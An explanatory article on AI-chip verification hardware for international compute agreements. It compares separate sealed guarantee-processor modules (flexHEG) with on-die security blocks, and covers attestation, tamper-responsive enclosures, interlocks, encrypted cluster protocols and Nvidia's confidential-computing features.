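# Separate Sealed Modules or On-Die Security Blocks: Where to Put the Verification Hardware for AI Chips

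## What verification hardware must prove and where it can sit

Verification hardware records or controls what an AI chip computes, so that an outsider can check whether the chip's owner is following a rule. Most proposals concern agreements between states. A state that limits its own AI training will want evidence that its rivals do the same. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Researchers disagree about where the verification hardware should go. Some would attach a separate processor with a simple, published design to the accelerator and seal both inside an enclosure. Others would rely on security circuits that the chip vendor builds into the same piece of silicon as the accelerator. An intermediate option is to put a small separate die inside the accelerator's package.

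The agreements this hardware would verify are still hypothetical. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November, but President Trump said the US is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### A claim and the two parties to it

Suppose a state declares a data center with 10,000 accelerators and claims that, over the past year, nobody used them to train a model above an agreed limit on computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of claim, made about a given set of monitored devices, as one that states might want to make to each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally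 peer-reviewed, calls the party that makes the claim the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, terms taken from computer security. The Prover may be a company or a government, and the Verifier may be a government body or a third party. In an agreement between two rival states, each would probably be both Prover and Verifier.

To believe the claim, the Verifier needs a record of the accelerators' work with almost no gaps. One possible limit is 10^25 floating-point operations. Above that figure, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 accelerator as 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. (Those are integer operations, but the order of magnitude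 carries over.) At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in just under six days. At a third of that rate, which is closer to real training, they would take about two and a half weeks, so a record that omits three weeks of the year would prove very little.

Separate records for each chip are not enough, because a large training run spreads over many accelerators, and each one viewed alone appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The Verifier has to know which accelerators exchanged data and so worked on the same model. It also needs assurance that the records come from these 10,000 chips and that nobody has edited them.

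The Prover will not hand over model weights, training data or code, which a rival would most like to steal. Petrie and colleagues propose that the devices combine their detailed records into one signed statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact count.

Baker and colleagues break the Verifier's work into subgoals that amount to three tasks. The first is to check declared uses, which means confirming that the Prover carried out the training runs it reported and that those runs satisfy the rule. The second is to find undeclared uses of declared chips. In the example, this means checking that the reported runs account for roughly all the work the 10,000 accelerators did. The third is to find chips that the Prover never declared.

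The placement of verification hardware matters mainly for declared chips, since a device attached to a known accelerator cannot reveal an unknown one. To find undeclared chips, a Verifier depends on tracking chips from the factory, satellite images and intelligence work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this search to fail before the other parts of an agreement do, as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so a hidden data center the size of the example one would be at the edge of that range. This limit matters because a Prover who wants to cheat will choose the task at which the Verifier is weakest. The one way hardware can help with hidden chips is through a lock, installed in every accelerator before it leaves the factory, that stops it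 from running prohibited work. A secret data center would then be of little use for a violation.

### From the die to the rack

The accelerator die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. An on-die security block sits among the signals it has to watch, and an attacker would probably need advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam machine, to alter those signals. Nvidia's accelerators already contain small control processors on the die. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding thousands of security blocks to each chip, each of which would check for an up-to-date authorization.

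The die shares a package with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's weights and intermediate results. A security chiplet could sit in this package as a small, separate die. The verification hardware could also sit in the memory stacks. Memory makers are trying to add processors to them, and Petrie and Aarne point out that such a processor would have direct access to the state of the workload.

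The package sits on a circuit board, along with power components and connectors. A guarantee processor, the separate chip that observes the accelerator and signs statements about its use, could also be mounted on this board. It can sit off the data path and take measurements such as power draw, or it can sit on the data path, so that everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. Petrie and Aarne call a component on the data path an interlock. An interlock lets the Verifier treat the accelerator as a black box, without having to trust its internal workings.

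Data-center operators can already replace two components that sit further out, the network interface controller (NIC) and the management controller. The NIC carries traffic between the server and the rest of the cluster and can read the accelerator's memory directly. The management controller supervises the server and has access to readings such as power use. It is easier to swap for a verification device than the NIC, but it is off the main data path, which gives an attacker more room to feed it false readings. An empty expansion slot could also hold a plug-in verifier.

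Several accelerators share a tray, and trays slide into a rack. At this distance from the chips, a Verifier can tap the network cables between servers or racks and meter the electricity.

Data rates fall steeply between an AI chip's memory and the wider network. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connection, and 128 gigabytes per second over the route to the wider network. A verifier near the die can therefore observe more than one at the network connection, but if it sits on the data path, it must also keep up with a higher data rate.

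Where to put the physical barrier is a separate decision. A secure enclosure could surround one chip, a board, a tray, a rack or, at the extreme, the whole building. The two decisions constrain each other, though, because a measurement is hard to trust if an attacker can reach the wire that carries it. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't need to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But they also hold more parts that may break inside a box nobody is supposed to open, and a single breach exposes more accelerators.

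### Signed statements and the keys behind them

Wherever the verification hardware sits, the Verifier receives evidence as a signed message. Trust in that message depends partly on a root of trust and secure boot. A root of trust is the component whose keys and first code every later security claim depends on. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run firmware, its lowest-level software, only if it has a valid signature from an approved party. That party is normally the vendor, although Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to give a Verifier the power to approve firmware instead.

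Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software on it. A typical exchange with one of the 10,000 accelerators would run as follows:

1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a private key and enters the matching public key in a list that the Verifier holds.
2. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks the firmware's signature and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
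3. The Verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number and sends both back.
5. The Verifier checks the signature against the public key, the hash against the approved firmware, and the random number against the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an older answer.

If everything matches, the Verifier knows that a chip with that key started with the approved firmware, but not what training it did during the year. To show that, the signatures must also cover the workload. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme from the company EQTY Lab in which keys in the server's main processor and its accelerator sign a record of the software first loaded, and a further key signs the code and data that come later. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm a declared training run. The scheme alone does not stop a developer from running other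 workloads without recording them. Baker and colleagues suggest preventing this with secure boot. If a chip accepts only firmware that always logs, the Prover cannot simply omit a run.

Confidential computing deals with the Prover's side of the problem by isolating and encrypting a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It also uses attestation to show which program is running. The two parties can examine a test program in advance, the Prover can supply an encrypted model, and the hardware can release only a signed pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined.

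Verification hardware works only if its keys stay secret and nobody can skip its checks. An attacker who holds the chip can, for instance, disturb its supply voltage just as secure boot checks a signature, and an unprotected device may then accept an invalid one. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, warns that firms do not typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A state that hosts the chips in its own data centers has both the resources and the access.

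### Hidden cheating and open breach

How strong the physical protection must be depends on whether the attacker is willing to be discovered. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and Petrie and Aarne use the last two. A covert adversary wants to break the rule while appearing compliant, because discovery would bring sanctions or end the other side's restraint. An overt adversary accepts discovery. It might be a state that has decided to leave the agreement and wants full use of its accelerators at once.

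A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough against a covert adversary, because interference leaves signs that an inspector can find by checking only a sample of units. If the Prover has opened 1,000 of the 10,000 enclosures, a random sample of 50 will include at least one opened enclosure with a probability of about 99.5 percent. If the Prover has opened only 100, that probability falls to about 40 percent, and the inspectors would need a sample of roughly 300 to raise it to 95 percent. These figures assume that an inspector always recognizes an opened enclosure, which is optimistic against a state's best engineers. However, a training run above the limit needs many accelerators, so the Prover would have to open many enclosures, which makes detection more likely.

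Tamper evidence suits claims about past use because an inspection can establish afterwards whether the enclosures stayed intact. It is not enough for promises about future use, since an overt adversary can cut open the enclosures, remove the verifier and start training, and an inspector's report of broken seals won't stop the training. Petrie and Aarne argue that a promise about future use is credible only if the enclosure is tamper-responsive and permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get around the verification logic or extract its keys.

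Erasing the keys prevents forged statements and protects stored secrets, but an accelerator that can run without those keys will keep computing. Petrie and colleagues therefore include an option to blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the chip.

Such a mechanism creates a new risk for the Prover, because it can destroy the Prover's expensive hardware. A false alarm could ruin an accelerator, and a rival who learned to trigger the response remotely could ruin thousands. Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that no remote command can trigger them.

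Ansari thinks treaties should aim for tamper-evident assurance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That standard seems more attainable for an agreement whose parties mainly fear secret cheating. It gives a state grounds to react to a breach but does not guarantee that its rival cannot commit one.

### Where the positions part

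An on-die block, a chiplet and a separate module could each, in principle, produce the signed statement about the 10,000 accelerators. Their supporters disagree about how much a rival should trust the statement. That depends largely on who can audit the verifier. A small processor with a published design is easier to examine than a block inside a proprietary accelerator, but someone still has to show that the manufactured part matches the design. It also depends on whether a successful attack exposes one device or every device with the same flaw, and whether anyone can repair the flaw after manufacture.

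Another risk is bypass, meaning use of the accelerator without its verifier or through a path the verifier does not observe. Petrie and Aarne expect added hardware to be easier to separate from the accelerator than circuits on the die, and would rely on the enclosure to compensate. According to Baker and colleagues, on-chip features also have the most direct view of an accelerator's code and data, while devices outside the chip have to infer part of what happened.

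Cost and timing may determine where the hardware goes before security arguments do. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers could bear a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with high-level political backing. They also set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, because AI development after 2030 may still run in data centers built this decade. A verifier that requires a new accelerator chip cannot be added to the accelerators already installed there. A security block on one vendor's die also does not cover another vendor's chips, and an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover both countries' accelerators.

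## The case for a separate module in a sealed enclosure

The same module could, in principle, work with accelerators from several vendors, and some versions could be added to accelerators already in use. Supporters also expect a rival state to trust a separate module more readily than circuits inside someone else's accelerator. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple developed in 2024 and 2025. It combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure that holds both the processor and the accelerator.

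### Why separate verification from computation

Accelerator vendors compete to bring faster chips to market. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that this pressure typically leads them to compromise on security testing, and that buyers are poorly equipped to notice. Even good security features may be tied so closely to the vendor's other proprietary systems that a government could not easily require a second manufacturer to copy them.

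Designers of a guarantee processor can set different priorities than accelerator designers do. According to Petrie and Aarne, the processor does not need to be as fast as an accelerator, and its designers can publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator vendor's trade secrets.

Baker and colleagues distinguish security features built into AI chips from two kinds of external device: network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. They count flexHEG among the network taps. They argue that external devices could be optimized for security and that some could be retrofitted to existing chips. They warn that the Verifier may not trust the supplier of a chip with built-in features, and that insecure chips might need to be replaced. They also treat the approaches as largely independent, so a flaw in an accelerator's own security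 features would not necessarily defeat a separate tap.

Baker and colleagues think the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, so the version that is easiest to retrofit is unlikely to be the most secure. They also expect Provers to find ways around both built-in and external hardware until research makes substantial progress. Specialization gives the designers of a separate verifier a better chance of making it secure, but that work remains to be done.

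A separate module can also be duplicated, which helps if the parties cannot agree on a common design. Aarne and Petrie describe two rival blocs each making a guarantee processor to the same specification, with the device locking if the processors' outputs ever differ. Each bloc can then rely on its own processor to block a backdoor in its rival's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the idea could survive an increase in overhead from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, and placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible. Duplication also creates a risk of sabotage, because one compromised processor could stop an accelerator from working.

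### How the proposal changed between 2024 and 2025

Dalrymple's original idea was a chip that would enforce internationally agreed rules without supervision. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, the software would have no bugs and the enclosure would withstand any tampering. No authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. The rules would also limit what future rules could do, so that no update could turn the device into a surveillance tool.

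A memo from August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), turned this idea into an engineering plan with two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks without leaving the device permanently inoperable, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The plan had four layers:

- a secure processor that decides whether a computation complies with the rules
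- connections that supply this processor with information, including the accelerator's instructions, a clock and messages from other devices
- tamper detection, with a mechanism that disables the accelerator
- an independent power source, so that an attacker cannot switch off the defenses by unplugging the device.

One suggested safeguard was a circuit that needs power to hold back a self-destruct mechanism, so that a loss of power would trigger the mechanism. The memo expressed hope of demonstrating prototypes by the end of 2025 and claimed that checking compliance on the device would remove any need for chip registries, location tracking or human inspections.

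In the interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each accelerator its own tamper-responsive enclosure, with a separate processor between the accelerator and the outside world. They also considered changing the firmware of existing accelerators, building the processor into the accelerator die, adding a power monitor, and governing groups of accelerators from network switches or server processors. They favored a separate chip with unambiguous access to the communication channels, partly because it would be easier to audit. It would also disrupt the accelerator's design process less and could be used with other accelerators.

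The paper acknowledges one major potential downside. Someone could intercept accelerators before anyone attaches the processor, and would then have unrestricted chips. The paper proposes pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator cannot operate without a particular processor. This weakens the claim to independence from the vendor, because the accelerator itself must then be designed not to run without the processor.

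The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned three further reports, which appeared in April 2025. They cover the overall concept, the technical options and the uses in international security. By then, the authors had concluded that key parts of the original vision were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip cannot observe malicious intent, so some information about its use may have to reach an authority. They also think complete trust in such a device would be unjustified until it had been widely used. Occasional physical inspections would therefore be necessary, and inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations, whereas the 2024 memo had described a device that would make both unnecessary.

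The reports also relaxed the design. They accepted verification without automatic enforcement as a full alternative, which needs only a tamper-evident enclosure. They allowed several accelerators to share one enclosure and one processor, now called a guarantee processor, and widened the definition of flexHEG to include versions on the accelerator die or in a chiplet. These changes make the proposal easier to build, but an early device would offer much weaker assurances than Dalrymple had in mind.

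A proof of concept under development in 2024 used off-the-shelf components, cost less than $5,000 per unit, and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in April 2025 takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. It can help test whether power use reveals the type of workload, but it does not test a processor through which all data must pass.

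### What the guarantee processor has to do

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to run general-purpose code, because nobody knows which rules future agreements will contain. It also needs a reliable clock for rules about time, random numbers for generating keys, and cryptographic circuits that do not reveal those keys through their timing or power use. It should have enough storage for months of logs, and it should accept new code only from authorized parties. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan are a starting point. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years.

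The simplest check is for an auditor to read detailed logs of the accelerator's work, but this reveals a lot to the auditor. The processor could instead try to recognize prohibited workloads from patterns in power use, memory use and network traffic. That keeps the details private but produces false alarms, and a developer might disguise a prohibited workload well enough to pass.

Petrie and Aarne are most hopeful about a third method, in which software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it. The declaration might state that the accelerator multiplied two particular blocks of numbers and stored the result. The guarantee processor then recomputes a random part of the result and compares its answer with the accelerator's.

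The need to recheck the accelerator's work determines how powerful the guarantee processor must be. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator has 192 streaming multiprocessors, the units that carry out its arithmetic, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match one of them. It could then recheck about half a percent of the accelerator's work. That may be enough to catch a false result, because such a result would usually contain many wrong numbers. If 500 numbers are wrong, a random check of one number in 192 has about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

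The calculation assumes that the accelerator cannot predict which numbers the processor will check, and that the processor reads the accelerator's real memory. The second assumption is harder to guarantee for an external device, because its memory reads may pass through several components that an attacker could alter.

The declared operations also produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, so a cluster of 100,000 would generate a gigabyte every second. No single device could keep the full record for long, so the guarantee processors would have to summarize it collectively. Petrie and Aarne say this method needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

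### Treating the accelerator as a black box

In the full flexHEG design, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, which is the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The interlock decrypts incoming data, records which device sent it and passes it on through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. Outgoing data takes the same path in reverse, and the interlock encrypts it so that only approved devices can read it. The guarantee processor can withhold the data if an operation would break a rule.

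This arrangement leaves the Verifier with fewer things to trust. If an accelerator reports its own activity, the Verifier has to trust the accelerator's circuits and firmware to report it accurately. With an interlock, the Verifier has to trust that the interlock works, that the enclosure is intact and that no other data path exists. A hidden circuit in the accelerator might still perform a secret computation, but any results it sent to another accelerator over a normal connection would have to pass through the interlock.

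Control over communication is very useful for enforcing limits on large training runs. An H100 running constantly at its peak rate would need about 160 years to perform 10^25 operations. Anyone who wants to exceed that total within a few months must use many accelerators, which have to exchange data. The interlock can record those exchanges even if its designers don't know how the accelerators work internally. Petrie and Aarne expect this to make the interlock faster to adapt to new accelerators and to reduce the information that vendors have to share.

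However, an interlock cannot measure how much arithmetic the accelerator performed from the data flow alone. The interlock's clock provides an upper limit, which is the accelerator's peak rate multiplied by the time elapsed. This limit counts idle time as work and relies on the vendor's figure for the peak rate. The accelerator's performance counters, the instructions sent to it, or its power use could provide a closer estimate. Using the counters means trusting the accelerator again, so the black-box argument is stronger for the links between accelerators than for the work inside each one.

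Faster accelerators may require a faster interlock, so Petrie and Aarne suggest an easier version that only reads the buffer and leaves encryption to other hardware. They consider a modified NIC the most promising place for outside developers to start.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Guarantee processors on different accelerators need a way to recognize each other and exchange data securely. Petrie and Aarne propose a seven-step protocol. Suppose an operator wants to connect accelerators A, B, C and D, each with its own guarantee processor, but an agreement allows only A, B and C to work together.

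1. The operator declares the network graph, a list of which devices may send data to which others. If all four are to communicate freely, the list contains 12 one-way connections.
2. Each guarantee processor finds the devices to which it must send data. For A, these are B, C and D.
3. A's processor sends this list to an outside governance system. The system returns an approval certificate and the public keys of B and C, but no key for D. It also refuses D's own request.
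4. Each processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. A's processor encrypts its session key once with B's public key and once with C's, and sends each of them a copy. B and C do the same, so the three devices exchange six encrypted keys.
6. Each processor decrypts the session keys it receives and can check that the sender has approval. If D has obtained A's public key from somewhere else and sends A a session key, A's processor finds no approval for D and rejects it.
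7. A, B and C load the accepted keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The result is a cluster of three that excludes D. D may be able to record the traffic on the cables but cannot read it, and the other three cannot decrypt anything D sends. D can still compute alone. An accelerator with no guarantee processor would be excluded in the same way, although the protocol does not stop a group of such accelerators from forming their own cluster.

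The third step can also work without an outside body if each guarantee processor looks up public keys in a table stored on the device. The table shows that D is genuine, but not whether it may join this particular cluster. To exclude D, the other processors would need their own rule, such as a maximum cluster size of three. The accelerator manufacturer would typically supply the table. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own version, so that others can compare them.

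Besides approving connections, an outside body could limit their bandwidth or duration. It would also learn the layout of every cluster before work began. States might welcome that transparency, but the body could then delay or block a workload. This arrangement would also depart from Dalrymple's hope that devices could enforce rules without reporting to anyone.

The enclosure is essential because the protocol shares keys among devices. AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. If an attacker breaks into device B, the keys stored there will also decrypt what A and C send to other devices, and the attacker could pass those keys to D. The attacker could also forge messages from A and C. Occasional signatures with each device's private key would make forgery harder but would not stop the attacker from reading the data.

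Once the cluster exists, the guarantee processors can count operations across it. To prevent double counting, each processor keeps a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed to its data, and updates an entry only when it receives a higher number. Suppose A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log then lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If each processor kept only a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes.

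The count can still miss work done elsewhere. An operator could bring in a partly trained model from another cluster and label it as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for outside data, or that the interlock could accept it only after a long delay. The delay would slow a violation but not prevent it. They estimate that with a three-month delay and a limit of 10^26 operations per run, reaching 10^27 through successive runs would take at least 30 months.

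### How much to put inside the enclosure

One type of enclosure has a conductive mesh in its walls and sensors that detect the change in the mesh's electrical properties when someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors running if the external power fails. Another type derives a secret key from the physical properties of the wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key. It needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to respond to some attacks. It is uncertain how well any enclosure would withstand an attack by a state.

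The enclosure's size determines which connections an attacker can reach. The table uses Nvidia's NVL72, a system of 72 Blackwell accelerators, as the example for trays and racks.

| Boundary | What it encloses | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | The accelerator die, and its HBM if the boundary follows the package | The circuit board and all links to other accelerators |
| One board | One accelerator with its memory, and a separate guarantee processor | All links to other accelerators |
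| One tray | Four accelerators, two server processors and four NICs | The NVLink switches and the other trays |
| One rack | 72 accelerators and nine NVLink switches | The network between racks |

A chip-sized enclosure can be added early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert the accelerator. However, a guarantee processor on a separate chip would be outside it, so this kind of enclosure suits an on-die block or a chiplet better. Petrie and Aarne would still consider a larger enclosure around the chip-sized one, to make it harder for an attacker to bring tools to the chip's surface.

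The board is the smallest boundary that can hold a separate module, and it is close to the 2024 design. When an accelerator fails, technicians can replace the whole sealed unit much as they replace accelerators now. But every link to another accelerator crosses the boundary and needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use very roughly 3 percent of the chip's computing power.

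A tray-sized enclosure would let one guarantee processor manage four accelerators, and it could follow standard server tray dimensions. In the NVL72, however, the NVLink connections run from each compute tray to switches in separate trays. Sealing only the compute tray would therefore leave the fastest links exposed, and they would still need encryption.

A rack-sized enclosure contains the NVLink connections, so the interlock has to guard only the slower traffic that leaves the rack. An interlock in the NICs suits this design because the NICs do not carry NVLink traffic. But the black box then contains 72 accelerators instead of one. At the H100's peak rate, 72 accelerators would need more than two years to perform 10^25 operations, though Blackwell chips are faster. An interlock at the edge of the rack could still help enforce a limit of that size, but it could miss violations of a much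 lower one.

Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators inside a large enclosure so that the system can keep working even if a few fail. This is easier in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's TPUs, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others. Spares do not help with security, since an attacker who opens one NVL72 rack gains access to all 72 accelerators.

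### What deeper integration would add

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in their flexHEG proposal that hardware integrated into the accelerator's board or main chip, rather than housed in a separate module, "would provide the best security and data access". Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die shields the signals. It also makes diversion harder, because the factory makes both in the same process and there is no later assembly step to skip. Spreading the verification circuits throughout the accelerator may also make them harder to disable.

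Their interlock could likewise be a block on the die, a chiplet near it, part of the memory stack or a separate relay. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues recommend developing an open-source block that could work as a separate chip or within a larger one. Engineers could test the design in a separate module and build it into accelerators later. Baker and colleagues suggest that built-in features could eventually give the smallest margins of error, while external devices may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable.

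The dispute is therefore partly about what to build first. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add verification hardware to all leading accelerator designs, and that older accelerators would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The older accelerators would thus lose their importance 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work, or later if the growth in computing power slows. If work started in October 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. They estimate that a retrofit or firmware update would take two to four years if integration is straightforward, which is faster but would still miss their 2027 target if the project started now.

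Even with more time, the question of trust would remain. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that deep integration makes outside audits difficult and the design harder to transfer to other accelerators. They suggest confining the guarantee processor to a dedicated block whose design the vendor can publish. A state that distrusts the vendor would still need to know how that block connects to the proprietary circuits around it.

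## The case for security blocks on the accelerator die

An interlock outside the accelerator can record the data that enters and leaves, but someone has to estimate the arithmetic in between. A circuit on the die can count operations as they happen. Ansari, citing the RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), explains that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic on its connections to other chips. The readings stay on the chip, so an attacker would have to alter the chip or take control of its firmware to falsify them.

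An on-die block also removes the later step of fitting a module, when a smuggler could divert the accelerator. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 accelerators, as many as the declared data center in the earlier example. If those accelerators had on-die blocks, they would still have them on arrival, but the blocks would help only if they could report to someone or stop the chip from working.

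CNAS based much of its 2024 case on features that manufacturers already ship. Makers of phones and game consoles use signed firmware and protected keys to stop owners from running unapproved software, and advanced AI chips contain similar circuits. The RAND report examined two ways to use such features in export control. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid license. A "fixed set" would limit which chips an accelerator can communicate with at high speed, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into a large cluster.

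Existing features shorten the work but do not complete it. According to Ansari, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If development started in December 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and late 2034. This is no faster than Petrie and Aarne's estimate for adding verification hardware to new accelerator designs, so on-die security has a head start only for tasks that today's circuits can already perform.

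### What Nvidia's accelerators already contain

Nvidia's data-center accelerators have had the basic parts of an on-die security block since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. During manufacture, Nvidia stores a private key unique to each chip in fuses on the die and issues a certificate for the matching public key. It also signs the firmware for the small on-die processors that start the chip, control its power and carry out requests from the server's driver.

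At startup, each piece of firmware checks and measures the next one before handing over control. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) calls this sequence a chain of trust and advises keeping its first link, the root of trust, as small and simple as possible. A root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but the manufacturer cannot easily patch it.

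For secure boot, the chip only has to store the manufacturer's public key, which is not a secret, and prevent anyone from overwriting it. For attestation, the chip must keep its own private key secret, as Ruiloba Portilla points out, because anyone who extracts that key can forge the chip's statements. An attacker who copied the key from one H100 could make another computer impersonate it, but could not use the key to load unsigned firmware onto the other 9,999 chips.

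The H100 was also Nvidia's first accelerator with a confidential-computing mode. In this mode, the server's main processor runs the customer's program in a protected virtual machine. The driver inside that virtual machine checks the accelerator's attestation, agrees on a session key with it, and encrypts the data that passes between them. Circuits on the accelerator block the rest of the server from reading its memory. The H100 does not encrypt its HBM, and Nvidia relies on the memory's position inside the package to protect the contents.

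Nvidia designed this mode for a customer who distrusts the data center's operator. Under a treaty, the customer and the operator may belong to the same state, and the Verifier distrusts both. The mode also switches off the H100's performance counters, because an operator could use them to infer details of the customer's workload. To get an operation count without giving up confidentiality, the parties would need new firmware that reads the counters inside the chip and releases only a signed total.

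### From the device key to a pass or fail

Nvidia's monitoring service for data-center operators, Fleet Intelligence, uses attestation outside confidential-computing mode. Suppose the declared data center contains a B200, an accelerator from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. A software agent on the server requests measurements of the B200's firmware and configuration, which the B200 signs using a certificate that leads back to Nvidia's root of trust. The agent sends this evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or fail. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily or on request.

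In the terminology of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Ruiloba Portilla explains that an attester supplies evidence, a verifier examines it, and a relying party uses the result. Here the B200 is the attester and Nvidia's service is the verifier. The treaty's Verifier would be only a relying party, because it would receive Nvidia's conclusion.

Another organization could examine the evidence instead. Intel's Trust Authority service, for example, supports attestation for both the H100 and the B200. But an independent service would still rely on Nvidia for information about which keys and firmware measurements are genuine. Nvidia publishes the certificates through its Device Identity Services.

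Passing an attestation check is good evidence that a genuine B200, with a key that Nvidia certified, was running approved firmware at the time of the check. An attestation can also show the accelerator's mode, including whether debugging is off. This may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether a cloud provider has tampered with a machine.

The treaty's Verifier needs more than these measurements, because they do not cover the programs the owner runs. An accelerator could pass every daily check for a year while taking part in a prohibited training run. Passing the checks also would not show that the owner had reported every workload or accelerator.

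### From one accelerator to a rack

Hopper's confidential-computing mode protects a single accelerator well, but large models need many accelerators. For servers with eight H100s, Nvidia offered a mode that encrypts traffic between the accelerators and the server's processors but leaves the NVLink traffic among the accelerators unencrypted. The customer therefore has to trust that nobody can reach those connections.

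Blackwell added encryption for NVLink but kept Hopper's attestation check for individual accelerators. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attestation software written for Hopper works on Blackwell without changes.

Vera Rubin NVL72, the next generation, connects 72 accelerators and 36 server processors in one rack. Nvidia presented it in January 2026 as its first platform to provide confidential computing for a whole rack, covering the accelerators, the processors and the NVLink connections. Attestation is harder at this scale because the customer needs evidence about dozens of accelerators, processors and switches, and also has to establish that they all belong to the same protected system. Even if all 72 accelerators passed attestation, a switch between them could still have altered firmware.

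For an agreement on large training runs, the Verifier has to know which accelerators worked together, so evidence about a whole rack could be more useful than a separate statement for each of its 72 accelerators. But the 10,000 accelerators in the example would fill about 139 racks, and the Verifier would still need evidence about the links between racks.

On-die encryption already performs some of the functions that Petrie and Aarne assign to the interlock. However, Ruiloba Portilla lists encrypted data as an obstacle for network taps. If the accelerators encrypt their traffic with keys that only the owner controls, an external verifier can record the traffic but cannot read it. A separate module may therefore need the accelerator's security circuits to share keys with it.

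### Certificates for a training run

A workload certificate would extend attestation from the firmware to the computation. It is a record, signed by the chip, of how a computation took place. In Ruiloba Portilla's examples, a certificate could show that a developer trained a model with specific code and data, or that a specific model produced an output from a specific input.

For a training run in the declared data center, the firmware could first hash the training program and the model's starting weights. During the run, it would hash the training data and, at intervals, the updated weights. Each record would include a hash of the previous one, so nobody could remove a record from the middle unnoticed. The accelerators would sign the records, and the Prover would keep the underlying files.

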